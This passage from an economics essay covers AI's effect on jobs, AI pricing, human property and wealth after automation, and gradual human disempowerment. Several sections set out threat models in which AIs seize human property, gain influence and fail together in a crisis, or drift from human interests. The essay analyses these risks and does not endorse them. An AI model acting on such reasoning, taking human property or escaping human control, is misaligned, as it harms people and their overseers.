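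Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed fifths had kept pace, it would be at 110% of its old level. It is instead at 89%, which is 19% below that level. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

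Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their work. This fits the task model, which predicts replacement in some jobs and higher demand in others. In a summary of the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at the textbook knowledge new graduates have than at knowledge from experience.

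Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing about an earlier version of the study in EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the gap to the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for each occupation's exposure to interest rates. That seems a good answer, but there are other doubts. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

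Using a US government household survey, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, either by itself or relative to that of older graduates and young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant rise over time.

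Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead adds to the gap in exposed occupations but not to unemployment. In the models' terms, displaced workers are moving to other tasks, possibly worse ones.

Evidence from other countries is more limited. *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews, 2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study that found little evidence that AI had made it harder for young Canadians to get work, though they were having more difficulty. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) finds that research has not yet established AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still make only modest use of it.

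France's central bank surveyed some 7,000 firms with 20 or more employees between February and April 2026 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31% of those, or about a fifth of all firms, had seen any productivity gains. The most common obstacle to using it more, cited by 38%, was a lack of things to use it for. In the United States, surveys from 2024 and 2025 cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that close to half of workers had adopted AI.

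Slow gains after quick adoption fit steady accumulation well, because firms still have to rearrange the work around each automated task. A gap for young workers that widens by a few points a year fits it well too. But the same data would also fit the early part of a much faster transition. In Hanson's model, wages rise until machines become cheap enough to compete directly, and in Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, wages collapse only after three years. Stable employment in 2026 is therefore good evidence that the transition has not already gone far, but weak evidence about the next few years.

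### Who keeps the savings

The models are of little use for working out what difference the number of AI sellers makes. Hanson, Korinek and Suh, and Restrepo all assume competitive markets. The *GATE* paper has an imaginary planner make all the investment decisions to avoid choosing a market structure. In a multipolar scenario, the number of sellers is one of the main things that affects how ordinary people fare.

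Suppose an employee does a task for $5.00, and an AI can do it with $0.10 of computing. If many sellers offer equally good AI, the price falls to about $0.10 and the customer saves $4.90. If there is only one seller, it can charge $4.90, and the customer saves $0.10. The employee loses the task either way. But the insurance company from the earlier example can cut its prices and attract more business only if AI sellers compete, and that extra business creates more demand for the work that people still do.

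Competition in a multipolar market helps people as customers, but it also speeds up automation and lowers the most they can earn in jobs that AI can do. A person who does a similar task for $3.00 keeps the work if AI costs $4.90 but loses it if AI costs $0.10. In Restrepo's terms, the most a worker can earn is what the employer would have to pay for the compute to replace them. If sellers charged three times their costs, the accountant's maximum wage would be $90,000 instead of $30,000.

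Real AI markets are somewhere between these cases, with a few leaders and cheaper followers. A leader can charge only for what it does better than a follower:

highest price = value of the leader's work − value of the follower's work + follower's cost

If the leader's work is worth $5.00 to a customer, and an open-weight model does work worth $3.00 for $0.10, the leader can charge up to $2.10, the price at which the customer gains $2.90 from either seller. Users' gains therefore depend on how good the second-best system is, and a leader that pulls further ahead keeps the whole benefit of its improvement until others catch up.

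Prices so far fit this pattern. Older capability soon becomes cheap, as GPT-3.5's did. Anthropic's high income per megawatt suggests a large margin at the frontier, although that income must also cover research and training.

Cheap AI won't necessarily lower the prices consumers pay. The firms Genre and Parpais surveyed expect larger productivity gains and slightly fewer jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their own selling prices. If they are right, competition among AI developers will mostly benefit the businesses that buy AI, and consumers will gain only where those businesses also have to compete on price.

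## What humans own and decide after the transition

Once machines do nearly every job better than people, most people will no longer be able to live on wages. They would have to live on property, gifts or payments from a state. How well they live would depend on whether AIs respect human property and how much people can still decide.

### Humans as retirees

Hanson expects people in this position to live much as retirees do now. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. They would look for low prices, people they like, and protection from theft and violence, rather than study how its inhabitants answer surveys about values. Hanson would judge future robots the same way. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, people have few skills to sell and mainly need robots to respect their property. In such a rich world, even a modest retirement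 income could buy a comfortable life.

AIs would want law so that they can trade and settle disputes with one another. If the same courts, banks and contracts also serve humans, robbing humans could damage a system the AIs rely on. Hanson makes this argument about brain emulations in *The Age of Em*, where he calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans become the retirees of the new world.

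Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, found this hope too weak. Emulations in the book think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* (2016), Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and puts the risk per human year at around 40%, which implies about 100 generations a year. At that rate, the chance per generation would have to be about 0.01% for the yearly risk to be 1%. Hanson replied that he was offering few guarantees and could say little about what happens after the age of emulations, which lasts a year or two.

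Caplan's calculation assumes the same risk of collapse in every generation, but a property system that has already survived 50 generations is probably sturdier than average. His point about speed still applies to any fast-thinking AI, because a legal order could last for what the AI experiences as centuries yet collapse within months of human time.

### What enclosure suggests about property

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a LessWrong post, accepts Hanson's side of the debate with Yudkowsky and argues that humans could still lose everything. As AI improves, keeping people alive becomes a less profitable use of resources. Farming peoples took land from nomads by force, and the post says English landowners enclosed common land the same way. It concludes that property rights fail once the gains in efficiency are large enough.

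The post also argues that fear of being robbed next wouldn't stop AIs from taking human property. AIs can share improvements with one another, so they have little to gain from fighting each other over resources. Humans can't adopt those improvements, so they are the only group AIs would find worth robbing.

A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human part, and the resulting fear and disorder destroy a fraction x of all wealth, the AIs end up with 1 − x instead of 1 − h. Seizure therefore pays only if

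x < h

AIs gain from seizing human property if the fraction of total wealth that the seizure destroys, x, is smaller than the fraction humans own, h. If humans own 40%, AIs gain unless the seizure destroys at least 40% of the total, but if humans own 1%, a loss of 2% is enough to make the seizure a mistake. AIs have less to gain from taking a small share, but they still gain if they can take it without disturbing anything else. The LessWrong post assumes that x is close to zero, while Hanson's argument requires x to be larger than h.

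Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that x would be large. Alaska's property is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the US Constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also cites Soviet Russia's attempt to abolish private trade between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, so expropriation can't explain the whole collapse.

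Filan replied that property rights are valuable because those who do useful work need them, which is no reason to extend them to humans who produce nothing. AIs could adopt a rule that denies property rights only to the unproductive, and every working AI would keep its own. Assadi answered that AIs that are productive now will later become obsolete. An AI that expects better models to replace it would want to keep its savings, so it has a reason to oppose such a rule. Even the best AIs might hesitate to support it, because weaker AIs that feared for their own property could refuse to work at the old wages.

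This is a good reply if AIs care about their own future as individuals. It is weaker if they can upgrade themselves indefinitely, as Filan suggested. It is also weaker if they care only about a goal that their successors will share, because such AIs don't need to provide for their own retirement.

The history is also less one-sided than the enclosure argument implies. Assadi notes that British rulers in India let some royal houses keep their land until 1948. He accepts that total expropriation probably served the colonisers' interests in Tasmania, and suggests this was because the Tasmanians had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. He concludes that AIs are most likely to rob humans if a powerful AI society appears suddenly, and least likely if many kinds of AI join human organisations over a long period, as they do in Hanson's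 scenario.

The examples of enclosure and nomads also leave out the possibility of buying the land instead of taking it by force. If an AI firm can use a field ten times as productively as its human owner, it can afford to buy the field and make the owner rich. Seizing it saves the firm only the purchase price. Many English commoners were in a worse position than such an owner because they had a customary right to graze animals or gather fuel but no title they could sell. Parliament also authorised much of the later enclosure by statute, so the people who gained from it had often written the law.

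Laws that apply equally to humans and AIs but dispossess humans are probably the greater danger for human owners in a multipolar world. Suppose a family's house stands on land that would earn $100,000 a year as the site of a data centre, and a new tax takes 80% of that sum from every landowner, human or AI. A family with an income of $50,000 can't pay the $80,000 a year and has to sell, after the tax has already removed most of the land's price. The family loses its home even though the law treats humans and AIs the same, as Hanson wanted.

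Laws shared by humans and AIs seem to give humans real but temporary protection. This protection works best while AIs are varied, depend on human institutions and can't easily coordinate, and it lasts only as long as humans have some influence over the law. A commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's site, points out that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely kept political power, citing Europe's aristocrats as an example.

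### How fast the human share could shrink

Humans could keep all their property and still end up owning almost nothing in relative terms. If human-owned wealth grows more slowly than total wealth, then

human share after t years = starting share × e^(−gap × t)

where the gap is the difference between the two continuous growth rates. With a gap of five percentage points, the share halves about every 14 years. The table assumes that humans start with 90% of all wealth, which grows by 10% a year while their own part grows by 5%.

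| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 14 | 45% | 2 times |
| 28 | 22% | 4 times |
| 50 | 7% | 12 times |
| 100 | 0.6% | 148 times |

The human share of wealth can shrink even if nobody steals anything. Suppose AIs and people earn the same return, but people spend 5% of their wealth each year and AIs reinvest everything. If humans start with 90% of all wealth, their share takes about 44 years to fall to 50%. The decline is slow at first because most of the total is human wealth, so total wealth grows only half a percentage point a year faster than human wealth. That gap widens towards five points as the AIs' share grows, and the human share eventually halves about every 14 years.

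Small thefts would also reduce the human share. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical LessWrong post from 2023, quotes Hanson's view that some AI-run ventures would periodically suffer "the equivalent of a coup", but that humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were a small part of the world. If AIs took over ventures holding 2% of human wealth each year and never gave them back, the human share would halve about every 35 years from this alone. The share could fall much faster if copies of one model ran all the ventures and seized them together.

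Growing richer in absolute terms protects people only when they buy things the economy can make more of, and it can't make more land. If the total value of land stays a constant fraction of all wealth, its price rises by 10% a year in the example, twice as fast as human wealth. After 50 years, humans' total wealth is 12 times as large but buys only 8% as much land as at the start.

All this assumes that AIs, or organisations no person controls, can own wealth. If people own every AI, whatever the AIs earn and save is human wealth, and the human share stays at 100%. Assadi's proposal to let AIs own property would give them a reason to respect property rights, but it would also let them accumulate wealth, and his article doesn't resolve this trade-off. In the interview, he suggests that a developer could keep part of each AI's earnings, which would slow the decline in the human share.

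### Which humans would own it

Most people own very little capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel ask what happens to inequality if capital can replace labour completely. They start from Thomas Piketty's theory that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because extra tools are of little use without workers to use them. When the rich accumulated capital, returns therefore fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers remove this check on inequality. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, and those who save most pull further ahead indefinitely.

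The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all capital became equally productive, income inequality would rise to the level of wealth inequality, about 0.75. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to rise above 0.75, because much of what poorer Americans own is housing, and ordinary houses don't help make robots or chips.

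Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines for their underused workers to operate. Children who inherit nothing could no longer make up for it through a career. In the long run, according to Trammell and Patel, almost everything would go to those who start out richest, save the most, bind their heirs to keep saving, and take large investment risks without staking enough to ruin themselves.

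One proposal is a steep, progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. But owners can move new investment to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the return is 5% a year and all new investment goes to the other country, the investor's capital there doubles in about a decade. If the return is 100%, it doubles in a year at most. Fast growth therefore makes international agreement on taxes more urgent, and probably harder.

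Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology industry, questioned whether any of this would matter if robots could make everything people want. TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026) reports that he also thinks people fixate on what others have even amid abundance. His question is fair for food, medicine and entertainment, but capital also buys land, media companies and political influence, which not everyone can have at once, however much robots produce.

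The result depends more on Trammell and Patel's own assumption that AIs are property that people own and leave to their heirs. A well-designed AI would be more patient than most heirs, take risks more carefully and be better at making binding commitments. If AIs could own capital, the same traits that concentrate wealth in a few families would then move it from those families to AIs.

### Losing influence without a takeover

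Several accounts of AI risk describe people losing control of the future while companies and governments carry on as usual. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) is an early example. In his scenario, machine learning is best at improving things that are easy to measure, so society gets better at raising reported profits and lowering reported crime than at making people better off or safer. At first people notice the difference and correct it. As the systems become harder to understand, the corrections also come to rely on AI and measurements, and human judgement gradually stops affecting society's direction. Christiano also described a second danger, in which AIs that seek influence behave well until a crisis in which many of them fail at once.

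Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) places the problem in the economy rather than in single systems. In his main story, companies automate their management one after another because automated rivals are faster. They increasingly trade with one another, forming what he calls a production web, which can keep growing without human workers or customers. Its factories eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water. No particular company is responsible, since another would replace any that stopped.

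*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to culture and the state. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions have never been able to function without people.

Their account begins with the economy. Pay for labour is about 60% of American output, and consumer spending is about 70%. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, which they have mainly because firms need their work. When AI does the work, more of the money goes to machines and their owners, so firms shift to serving them. A firm that waits for human managers to approve each decision falls behind one that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which makes human workers even less competitive.

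Culture used to have a natural limit on how harmful it could become, because an ideology that destroyed its believers lost the means to spread. If AIs write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea can spread without being good for any human community. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instruction can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

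States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gave governments a reason to educate people and extend their rights. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too. It could also police its population with machines that always follow orders.

Each of these changes weakens the remedies for the others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens now depend for their income on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying for further automation. It isn't enough for each AI to do what its user asks, because an AI that lobbies for a company as instructed can still help reduce voters' influence.

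*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because people's values determine how they vote and what they regulate. As evidence, it says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. This claim is stronger than the research supports. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant change in political polarisation. Culture may still matter a great deal, but nobody has shown that the process starts there.

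### Resistance, reversibility and early measurements

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. He therefore expects futures that branch, reverse or jump, and considers a smooth slide towards powerlessness unlikely.

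He is right that people rarely accept a large loss of status quietly. But Kulveit and colleagues do give reasons why resistance might fail, including better surveillance and the pressure on each state to keep up with others. Resistance has to succeed in most of the important countries, or those that automate fastest will gain an advantage over the rest. Trammell and Patel point out that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which people might keep after they lose their jobs. That could preserve some bargaining power, but it is a dangerous basis for democracy and gives a government more reason to watch everyone.

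It is also hard to tell when delegation has become disempowerment. A patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't lost control of their life. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that humanity could become permanently powerless while remaining prosperous, but say that delegation alone doesn't establish this, because people must also have lost every realistic way to take the decisions back. A city that lets AI run its water supply could test for this by checking every year whether its own staff can still run it and whether another supplier could take over.

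The largest measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

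Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common, especially after May 2025, though the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation. This supports one part of the gradual account, since a company that trains its models to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse.

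The study provides little evidence about society as a whole. Every conversation could leave its user better informed even as employers and governments stopped needing that person. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A sustained rise in both, together with failed attempts to reverse particular decisions, would be much better evidence that humans were losing control than any number of chat records.

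### Competition among AIs

The way a population of AIs uses its wealth can change even if no AI in it changes its values. Suppose 99% of AI-controlled wealth belongs to AIs that spend 5% of their wealth a year on human welfare, and 1% belongs to AIs that reinvest everything. If both kinds earn the same return, the second kind will hold half the wealth after about 92 years and 99% after about 184. Because the generous AIs' wealth grows more slowly, a developer who aligned one of them perfectly would have done little to improve the long-run result.

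AIs can also change as developers and other AIs copy and modify them. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to align, but thinks later ones will drift because people will copy some kinds more than others, and because a model's values aren't stored separately from everything else it has learned. If each new generation had a 99% chance of keeping a commitment to humans, about 37% of lineages would still have it after 100 generations. But unlike animals, AIs can keep an exact copy of an ancestor and could correct many of these errors by comparing each new version with it.

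*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment as continuous maintenance. In its account, a fixed amount of human oversight keeps AI systems aligned only up to a certain point, after which alignment decays unless people get better at steering them. The paper warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity rises sharply while human control almost disappears. One remedy it proposes is to use AI to teach people skills they would once have learned on the job.

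Selection favours AIs that save, but those could include AIs that care about humans. Such an AI could reinvest as much as its rivals for a century and then spend the money on people. Basic support for humans could also become very cheap relative to AI wealth. Suppose it costs 1% of AI-controlled wealth today, the cost stays fixed, and the wealth grows by 10% a year. After 50 years it would cost less than 0.01%, and AIs that refused to pay would gain almost no advantage. The assumption of a fixed cost works for food and medicine but much less well for land and energy, which become more valuable to AIs as the economy grows.

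Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence* compares human workers to the horses that engines replaced, but notes that people, unlike horses, own capital. If anyone can copy digital minds, however, their numbers could grow until the average mind earns only enough to keep running. Competition might also favour minds that no longer have conscious experience. The result would be what he calls a "Disneyland without children", a world full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

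Bostrom argued in an earlier essay, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), that avoiding such an outcome might require a singleton, because only a single decision-making agency could control which traits spread. A common rule could achieve some of that control with less central power. In the example above, if every AI had to contribute 5% of its wealth each year to human welfare, the AIs that prefer to reinvest everything would lose their advantage. But the rule would have to cover everyone and would be as hard to enforce as Trammell and Patel's global tax on capital.

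### What depends on emulations

*The Age of Em* describes a complete economy after the transition. Trillions of emulations, most of them copies of a small number of exceptional people, do almost all the work and earn close to what it costs to run them. The economy doubles every month or faster. Ordinary humans do very little, but at first own much of this world and become extremely rich.

Caplan called the growth rate the book's craziest claim, arguing that legal, political and natural obstacles would multiply as growth sped up. Hanson answered that similar obstacles must once have seemed to rule out the jump from farming to industry. He said they might delay the new era, but the book was mainly about what happens after people overcome them. Neither argument depends on whether the workers are emulations or ordinary software, and several of the book's other conclusions don't either.

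| Conclusion in *The Age of Em* | Does it hold for AI that accumulates as software? |
|---|---|
| Competition pushes workers' pay close to their running costs | Yes, if anyone can copy them cheaply |
| Humans live on capital | Yes, while the law protects it |
| A few originals supply most workers | Probably, with a few trained models in place of a few people |
| Workers think and organise much as humans do | Partly, because models learn from human writing |
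| Workers have personal ties to living humans | No |
| Workers' lives have moral value | Much less certain |

Hanson gave two reasons why emulations might leave human retirees' property alone: they would share legal and financial systems with humans, and many would have direct social ties to them. An emulation might remember its parents or have a living original. Software workers have no such ties, which weakens Hanson's hope for human retirees, because only the shared systems are left to restrain these workers. On the other hand, partial automation gives AIs and people years of working under the same contracts and courts, while emulations would arrive suddenly.

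Whether the workers are conscious also affects how bad it would be for humans to lose their place. Caplan complained that Hanson writes as if emulations were obviously as human as anyone else, which would explain why the book says so little about biological people. A reader who agrees with Hanson can see a world of emulations as a strange continuation of humanity, even if biological humans eventually own none of it. A world run by accounting programs and language models is much harder to see that way, because nobody knows whether they would be conscious and able to benefit from it.
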